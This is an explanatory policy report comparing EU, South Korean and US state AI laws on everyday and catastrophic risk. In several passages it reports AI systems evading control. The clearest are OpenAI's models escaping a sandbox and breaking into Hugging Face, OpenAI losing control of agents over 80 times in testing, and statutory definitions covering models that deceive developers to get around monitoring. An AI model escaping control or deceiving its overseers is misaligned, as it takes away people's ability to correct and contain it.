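The last two rows can include everyday harms, such as a patient taking the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. Companies must consider near misses when they review their own policies, but the law requires them to report only serious incidents. Britain's proposed cyber law has a similar gap.

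### What a signature changes

A company that declines to sign the code has the same duties under the Act as one that signs. The European Commission offers signatories more predictable supervision, mainly checking whether they follow the code. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also consider any commitments the company made under the code.

However, signing the code is not a full defence. Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Under European product law, regulators presume that a product is lawful if it follows an official technical standard, unless they can show otherwise. The code doesn't create that presumption. The Digital Omnibus confirmed this in 2026, describing codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code through a further legal act.

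Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories when the Commission published the first list in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories therefore include most of the companies that build frontier models, along with much smaller firms that are unlikely ever to use the safety chapter.

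Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to the news site TechInformed. It must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta signed nothing and argued that the code was too restrictive. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still absent in September 2026. If one of them offers a systemic-risk model in Europe, it has the same duties as a signatory, even if the model is open-weight, because the Act excuses open-weight models from some paperwork only if they pose no systemic risk.

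The code can influence even companies that don't sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the AI Office expects developers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Under that approach, officials would assess a company that refused to sign against much the same standards.

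### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict or recall the model. It can also impose fines, which companies can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. The American government had an equivalent power in practice when it shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the Commission's power has published grounds and a route of appeal.

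The Commission first used the powers on 24 August, when it sent requests for information, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If Mondaq is right, most of the letters concerned copyright and transparency, although the summer's hacking incidents had drawn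 attention to extreme risks.

A request for information comes before any formal investigation. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also told the companies to get their house in order. No fine or recall under the model rules had become public by early December.

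This might be ordinary caution, since four months is little time to investigate a company and hear its defence. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as happened with earlier European laws on data and cybersecurity. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

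Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Before its enforcement powers began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to its president, Ursula von der Leyen, arguing that the law would lose credibility if officials never used penalties. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. But a large fine on an American developer would cause political problems. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

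Staffing is another constraint. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They admired Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited experts from the leading companies despite having no law to enforce. The Digital Omnibus now requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, but it sets no number and leaves funding to the normal budget process.

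The AI Office also relies on outsiders to report problems, and since August it has had three channels for this. Members of the public can complain about AI systems the Office supervises, but not anonymously, and not about whether developers of general-purpose models are meeting their duties. Employees and contractors can report both kinds of problem anonymously. Companies that build on someone else's model can report its developer. Someone outside the industry who suspects that a general-purpose model is unsafe therefore has no formal complaints tool for it.

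### Which half of the law was late

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules just before most of them were due to start. Critics could object that people harmed by everyday AI have to wait while the rules for extreme risk went ahead.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
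| Transparency duties | August 2026 | Unchanged, but existing generators had until December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on AI-made sexual abuse images | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The criticism is correct about the most demanding duties. The high-risk tier contains almost all the rules that would make a company check a hiring or lending system for bias before selling it, and these are now 16 months late. But other rules on everyday risks are still moving ahead. Chatbots must identify themselves, deepfakes need labels, and the new ban on sexual images is stricter than anything in the original Act. The Commission can also act under other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services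 Act, which covers online platforms, after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the site, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

The high-risk tier also includes AI safety components in critical infrastructure, where a single failure could injure many people, so it covers more than everyday harm. An operator that puts a faulty AI controller into a transport network gets the same extra time as a firm that sells software for reading CVs.

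In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and member governments adopted the Commission's reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, so companies had no agreed way to show that a high-risk system complied. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities and testing bodies that would check these systems. According to the amending law, keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than was justified, and the delay was not meant to lower the level of protection.

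These reasons help explain why the two halves moved at different speeds. The systemic-risk rules concern a handful of companies, one enforcer in Brussels and a code that was ready in 2025, while the high-risk rules concern thousands of companies and 27 sets of national authorities. But the model rules also lacked official technical standards, and they could take effect because the Commission had arranged for a code to fill the gap. It could have tried the same approach for products such as hiring software, where the main tests for bias are well known. The delay to the authorities would have been harder to work around, since companies cannot get certificates until there are testing bodies to issue them.

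The transitional rules extend the delay for many people beyond the official dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus clarifies that the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A vendor could launch a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Frequent software updates might end the exemption sooner, depending on how regulators interpret a "significant" change. Systems meant for public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030. Until the new duties apply, someone rejected for a job by a biased system has to rely on discrimination and data protection law, as in Britain.

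## South Korea: one statute with two sets of duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it has two sets of duties. One covers "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields such as hiring, lending and health care, where most harms are everyday ones. The other covers very powerful "high-performance" models, defined mainly by how much computing went into training them. A third, lighter rule requires companies to tell users when a service uses generative AI and to label its output.

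The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared and then lifted martial law. According to APC, an international network of digital rights groups, both main parties backed it and only civil society organisations were critical. Much of the Act is industrial policy. Its table of contents lists seventeen articles on developing AI technology and industry, and six on what companies must do (Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2026).

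Officials presented the Act as the first national law with safety duties for frontier AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The claim is true only because EU law is not national law. The EU's duties for the most powerful models had begun five months earlier, though the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

### Ten fields and a test of seriousness

The translation of the statute in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* gives a two-part definition. A high-impact system is one that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be used in one of ten fields:

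- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data in criminal investigations
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- operation of transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for a service
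- assessment of pupils in schools.

The government can add fields to the list by decree. The list includes nuclear plants and water supplies, so this set of duties covers some possible disasters as well as everyday harms.

A system's field depends on where a company uses the AI, not on the company's industry. A car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is in the hiring field, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo points out in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a newspaper column. The second test separates systems within a field. Software that corrects spelling in a CV only helps the person who reads it, while software that scores and ranks applicants in effect decides who is rejected. Under the ministry's guideline, the assessment considers how widely a risk spreads, how serious and frequent it is, what happens when the system fails, and how far people actually intervene. The 2025 draft also allowed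 assessors to weigh a system's benefits and social acceptability, according to *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL). This gives companies considerable room to argue, because a useful system can still injure people.

The test could lose most of its force if human involvement exempts a system. At a briefing just before the law took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT said that it would consider a system high-impact only if no person was involved in the decision. In practice, it said, that meant little more than self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive without a human ready to take over (SBS, *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*). On that reading, almost all the hiring and lending tools on the market would fall outside the class, and a bank could take its loan-scoring software out of it by having a clerk approve every result. Lee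 thinks that would be hard to defend if the clerk merely copied the software's ranking, and that a process with only an approval button would leave a record of how little the clerk had checked.

### What each set of duties requires

If the bank's software does count as high-impact, the bank must tell applicants in advance that it uses such a system. It must also plan how to manage risks, protect users, and explain the main criteria behind a result and the data used in training. It has to put people in charge of the system and keep documents to prove it has done all this. A draft of the decree also required it to publish these measures, apart from trade secrets, according to Asia Business Daily.

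The bank only has to "make efforts" to assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. Government bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment, which creates the incentive to do more.

| | High-impact AI | High-performance AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One of ten fields, plus a serious effect on life, safety or rights | At least 10^26 training operations, plus advanced technology and serious risk |
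| Main duties | Tell users; manage risks; explain results; protect users; human oversight; keep records | Find, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life; monitor and respond to accidents; report to the ministry |
| In the class in January 2026, according to the ministry | Little beyond Level 4 self-driving cars | No model in effect |

The decree sets the second boundary at 10^26 operations in total, ten times the EU's figure. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists two further conditions: the system must use cutting-edge technology, and its risks must be capable of significantly affecting users' safety and fundamental rights. The EU places a developer that crosses its compute threshold in the upper tier unless the developer successfully argues otherwise, whereas the Korean ministry also considers what the model was designed to do.

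Ministerial notices set the reporting details. The 2025 drafts gave developers three months to submit their first safety report, one month to report changes and seven days to report a serious incident, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In January the ministry said that practically no model in Korea or abroad met the threshold for these duties. It has also said that a company would need to run tens of thousands of graphics processors for months to reach it, and that no Korean company is covered in practice (ZDNet Korea, *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법*, 2026). Later public accounts of the law name no model that has met the threshold. If one does, it will probably be foreign, and its developer must then have a representative in Korea to deal with the ministry.

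### Small fines, and none for at least a year

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A company can be fined directly only for failing to tell users that a service runs on high-impact or generative AI, or for failing to appoint a representative in Korea when it has no office there. If a company lacks safety measures, as when a bank has no risk plan for its loan software, the minister must first investigate and order it to correct the fault, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

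For a large company, the order is the more serious threat. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, explains that the minister can make a company stop supplying a high-impact system until the missing safeguards are in place. A shutdown of a few weeks could cost a hospital software firm far more than $20,000. But the Act has no list of banned uses, so a social scoring system that would be illegal in the EU could be lawful in Korea if it complied with privacy and discrimination laws.

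Before the law took effect, companies asked the ministry to suspend the duties. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused in December 2025 but promised flexible enforcement and a pause on fines. The pause also covers investigations and lasts at least a year, so no company can be fined before late January 2027. Companies must still comply with the duties during the pause.

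*South Korea's AI Act: designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, criticises the draft decree, arguing that the government neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach (IAPP). The first year supports that argument, but enforcement could change after the grace period, when a minister who wants to use the law's powers will still have them.

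### How guidelines fill in the statute

Korean AI rules come in four layers. The Act sets duties, the decree adds numbers and procedures, ministerial notices specify what to document and when, and guidelines supply checklists and examples. Guidelines are not binding, but a company that wants to know what officials expect will read them first.

The labelling rule relies on a guideline for its detail. The Act requires companies to label AI-generated content but does not explain who counts as the supplier when several firms are involved, or what a label has to look like. The guideline, published the day before the law took effect, puts the duty on whoever offers the AI service directly to users, including foreign firms such as Google and OpenAI. A studio that makes a film with AI tools is exempt because it supplies a film rather than an AI service. Inside a chatbot, an on-screen notice is enough.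 A downloaded picture needs either a visible mark or machine-readable data, but a deepfake always needs a label that people can recognise (Herald Business, *딥페이크는 필수, 유튜버·웹툰 작가는 제외*, 2026).

Companies were still confused eight months later. The ministry's support desk had received 461 online questions by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*. One complaint was about invisible watermarks. The guideline allows them but requires companies that use them to tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content, so a company gains little by hiding the mark.

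Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that people can judge "significant impact" differently depending on their point of view. Seon wants the criteria set out in the Act or in binding regulations, because they determine a company's legal duties. A guideline is quicker to change, but a company that relies on its examples has no guarantee that a court will accept them.

### Asking the ministry

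Before releasing a product, a developer must decide for itself whether the product is high-impact. Lee advises companies to keep a written record even when the answer is no, since otherwise they can't prove that they checked. Companies that are still unsure can apply online for the ministry's confirmation, attaching a description of the product and an outline of its training data. The support desk gives free advice beforehand but does not decide whether a product is high-impact. Under the draft decree, the ministry had 30 days to reply, and it can take longer over difficult cases.

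By mid-September 2026 the ministry had received only a little over ten requests for an official answer, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). It estimates that about 1,800 Korean companies come under the Act, so fewer than one in a hundred had asked. Companies do wonder about the issue, as their 117 questions to the support desk show. They may prefer an informal conversation to an official answer because a yes brings duties, and during the grace period there is no penalty for guessing wrong.

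The ministry is rewriting its two high-impact guidelines, on classification and on duties, using cases of harm it has collected. It is aiming for January 2027 and has promised to publish them by mid-2027. If the work slips and the grace period ends after exactly a year, companies could face fines for some months under guidelines that the ministry itself considers too vague. The ministry could avoid this by extending the grace period, which it promised would last at least one year.

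Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, sees clearer rules as a way to speed up AI development. When calls to slow that development spread in the summer of 2026, Bae said South Korea was in no position to slow down and should aim for responsible speed.

### Objections from companies

Companies mostly object that they can't tell what the law covers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, argued before the law took effect that its definitions covered ordinary tools and that its compute threshold was crude (*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, 2025). The law's reach has been narrower than ITIF feared, given how few systems the ministry counts under it. Some in the government agree with the criticism of the threshold. In March 2026 the ministry gave a new working group on reform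 a list of points in the Act that might need changing, including a move from training compute to a model's actual risk.

In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, sent the ministry nineteen requests. It asked whether the law covers AI that a company builds for its own staff. It also asked that a firm that turns another's general office software into a high-impact system should manage the risk itself, as EU law provides (Newspim, *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"*). This second request is reasonable, since the original developer may never learn how the buyer changed the software's use.

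The ministry has responded mainly with reassurance. Kim Kyung-man, who headed its AI policy office in January, conceded the law was imperfect and said officials would revise it while it was in force. The ministry's March list also included limiting high-impact AI to systems "intended" for a listed field, whereas the Act now covers any system used in one. This change would spare developers whose general-purpose tools are used in a hospital without their knowledge, but it would also give vendors a reason not to disclose uses they could easily foresee.

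### Objections on behalf of the people affected

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November that the Act's duties fall on companies that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own scoring software could argue that it provides loans, not AI. If that argument succeeded, the bank would not have to tell loan applicants that software had judged them, and applicants who don't know this can hardly contest the result. Kang does not think the bank is clearly exempt but wants the government to rule the argument out (Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*). The industry federation's request need not conflict with this, because it asks for an exemption only for in-house AI that is not high-impact.

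Kang also finds it unclear whether insurance pricing or automated share trading counts as high-impact, and how the hiring field extends to other decisions about staff. A Progressive Party bill would settle part of this by adding systems that assign work or manage employees to the high-impact list, according to Ahn's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026). It was one of nine amendment bills introduced in about six weeks that summer. Another would let the state designate models that endanger national security, so the extreme-risk side of the law could cover models regardless of their compute.

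The Act does little for people who have already been harmed. It gives them a right to an explanation of a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible, but refusing to give one isn't among the offences that carry a fine. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar that the Act doesn't deal adequately with compensation or with how developers and operators should share the blame. AI agents make blame harder to assign, because an agent may take many steps in a few seconds and it may be impossible to tell which one went wrong. Jeong wants records that allow investigators to reconstruct an accident, and rules on which actions need a person's approval first.

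An OhmyNews columnist argues that a law organized by field can't control agents that move between fields. The criticism is fair for the high-impact duties. The high-performance duties apply to a model whatever field it is used in, but no model is currently subject to them.

On 6 November the president's AI strategy council adopted principles for future AI laws. Under these principles, ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and make the criteria clear and predictable for companies. The government should act at once when a risk to life or basic rights is confirmed and the law clearly has a gap (OhmyNews). That could help the loan applicant only if officials accept Kang's point that a gap may exist. Jeong wants better remedies but urged lawmakers to study the social and economic effects of any new rule before passing it.

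## California, New York and Illinois: statutes for catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that regulate AI developers only on extreme risk, and they deal with everyday harms in separate laws. South Korea's statute covers both. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main Illinois duties start a year later.

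The three laws are close copies of one another. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She had already agreed with legislators to rewrite the act along the lines of California's law, and she signed the new version in March 2026. Illinois enacted its law in July. The same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers will offer their models in all three.

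### More than 50 people or $1 billion

All three laws define catastrophic risk almost exactly as the federal FRONTIER Act would: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, gives in full:

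- provide expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" excludes much of what people fear. If a gang used a model to write malicious code, chose the targets itself and shut down a city's hospitals, causing $2 billion in damage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because people directed it. The same attack would meet the definition if the gang gave the whole job to an AI agent and left it unsupervised. The 2025 intrusion in which a model did 80–90% of the work while people made the critical decisions would be hard to classify.

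The laws also exclude information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. An early draft of SB 53 set the threshold for people harmed at 100, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. As under the FRONTIER Act, harms from separate incidents aren't added together, so the harm from a chatbot that encouraged a thousand teenagers to hurt themselves would not meet the definition.

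### Who has to comply

As in the FRONTIER Act, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety policy, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework".

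| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety policy and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
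| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and the provisions on fines cover only large developers. A start-up that crosses the compute threshold before it has much revenue therefore has duties but faces no fine under these laws for ignoring them. California's legislature also acknowledged a gap in the compute threshold, finding that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future. It told the state's technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

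### Holding a company to its own policy

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures and testing for large models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, covers much the same models but has weaker requirements.

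Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety policy. The policy must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, whether it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The statute doesn't prescribe an answer to any of them. But if a company writes that outside biologists will test every model before release, and then releases one without the test, it has broken the law and may have to pay up to $1 million. Developers made similar promises at the 2024 Seoul summit, but there was no penalty for breaking them.

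The first dispute over such a promise came within six weeks. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the policy then called for special safeguards against the model deceiving its makers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. The company said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not do, but it admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability.

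The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Enforcement is awkward when a company interprets a rule it wrote itself, as OpenAI was doing. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but this exception does not cover failures to follow the policy. A court could therefore interpret the policy differently from OpenAI and find a violation even if the company had been sincere.

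### A weak policy that a company keeps

Suppose a developer's policy is to give each new model a written biology quiz and withhold the model only if it answers every question correctly. The next model scores 95%, and the company publishes the score and releases the model. The company has covered the topic, told the truth and followed its policy, so the attorney general has almost no grounds for a fine. He could argue that the policy is too thin to describe the company's approach, but that argument might work only if the policy were nearly blank, and it is unlikely to work when the policy clearly describes a bad test.

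New York's wording is slightly tougher than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them. Requiring detail discourages vague answers, but a company can still describe a weak test in detail. New York's new AI office, inside the state's financial regulator, can write further rules on reporting and publication, but the Act does not expressly let it set a minimum level of safety.

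A company can also lower its standard later. It has 30 days after a material change to its policy to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently relax a test just before a launch and explain the change afterwards. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, but none of the three state laws gives officials that power.

The design also penalises candour to some extent, since a strict and precise policy gives prosecutors more to enforce than a loose one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the duty as adopting a voluntary plan of the company's choice and being honest about it, which he called a low floor. The case for the design is that legislators didn't know the right test for biological risk, and a number written into law in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. Publication at least lets journalists, customers and rival companies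 see that one developer relies on a quiz while others use laboratories. The legislature conceded in SB 53 that safety would still depend partly on developers taking due care.

### What Illinois's auditors can check

Outsiders can read a company's policy, but they can't easily tell whether the company follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a campaign group's critique, argues that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions if there are no audits. A draft of SB 53 included audits, delayed until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. New York also dropped audits, along with protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

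Illinois restored the audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its own safety policy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors with a financial interest in the company and prohibits payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, describes any material departures and assesses whether the staff in charge of safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to proving that its processes work as intended.

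The company in the example would pass its audit, because the auditor would confirm that it gave the quiz, recorded the score and applied the rule. The audit is still valuable because it would catch the more likely failure, in which a company with a good policy skips a step under pressure to release. However, the auditor's independence is limited. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and for security reasons can insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

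Whistleblowers are the other source of inside information. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on their reports. In California, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Employees in other roles don't have these protections, though California's general whistleblower law may help them.

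### The incident that SB 53 missed

Companies have to report only "critical safety incidents", of which the statutes define four types. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

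OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 did not require a report because nobody was hurt, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which adds that the law exempts the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exemption may not cover this test, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability rather than deception of its own staff. Even then, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The gap was partly deliberate, since amendments to the bill narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a later Assembly committee analysis.

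New York's 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because the event did not qualify as a reportable incident. Even if it had, the public might not have heard about it. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws, and officials will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. He states in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). He wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct,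 and court orders. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled yet.

SB 53 doesn't replace a company's other legal duties, so the developer with the quiz could face a similar suit even if it had followed its policy. A judge could then order the developer to change how it tests models, which SB 53 doesn't let anyone do. However, such a suit usually needs an incident first, and the judge has to work out what safe testing would have been.

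### Separate laws for everyday harms

California regulates common harms product by product. Its laws require developers to disclose information about their training data, put hidden labels on AI-generated images, video and audio, and get consent before copying a person's voice or likeness. The most detailed rules cover companion chatbots, which give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Newsom signed a stricter version of these rules, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026.

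According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), an operator must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. Before offering a new chatbot to children, it must assess the risks, document how it will reduce them, and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. By default, a child can use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Notifications are off, and lasting memory is disabled for most children. Only a parent can change these settings.

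The state limits how long a child may chat with an AI companion, but lets each developer decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. This makes some sense, because legislators can see how children fare under a time limit and revise it.

New York has also passed laws on chatbots and synthetic media, and Illinois has laws on biometric data and AI in employment. Texas bans the development of AI that encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes. General law covers some of the harms that AI statutes do not. At least eight states had sued OpenAI by November over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

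Colorado abandoned its attempt to address biased decisions through one broad statute. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination in all "high-risk" systems. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts that legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, while industry attacked the law and a federal lawsuit challenged it. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original never took effect.

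Colorado's new law covers automated tools that make or materially influence "consequential decisions" about people. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and relies on disclosure, documentation and rights for the people affected. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it (Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026)). Colorado now regulates everyday harms much as California regulates catastrophic ones, although a company could already measure bias in a lending tool. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge from Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

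### The federal attempt to override state laws

President Trump's administration has spent more than a year trying to stop states from writing such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump tried to reach a similar result without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and made states with such laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

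An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state statute, as Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at every stage. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, but in May the Commerce Department's review and the work the order had assigned to two other agencies were still stalled (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*).

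In March the White House asked Congress to limit state regulation of AI. Its blueprint would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). That would threaten SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it more directly than the chatbot laws, because they regulate how developers build and test models. The argument for the limit is that a model is the same product in every state, so one set of rules should govern how companies make it. The argument against it is that there are no binding federal rules on catastrophic risk to replace the state laws.

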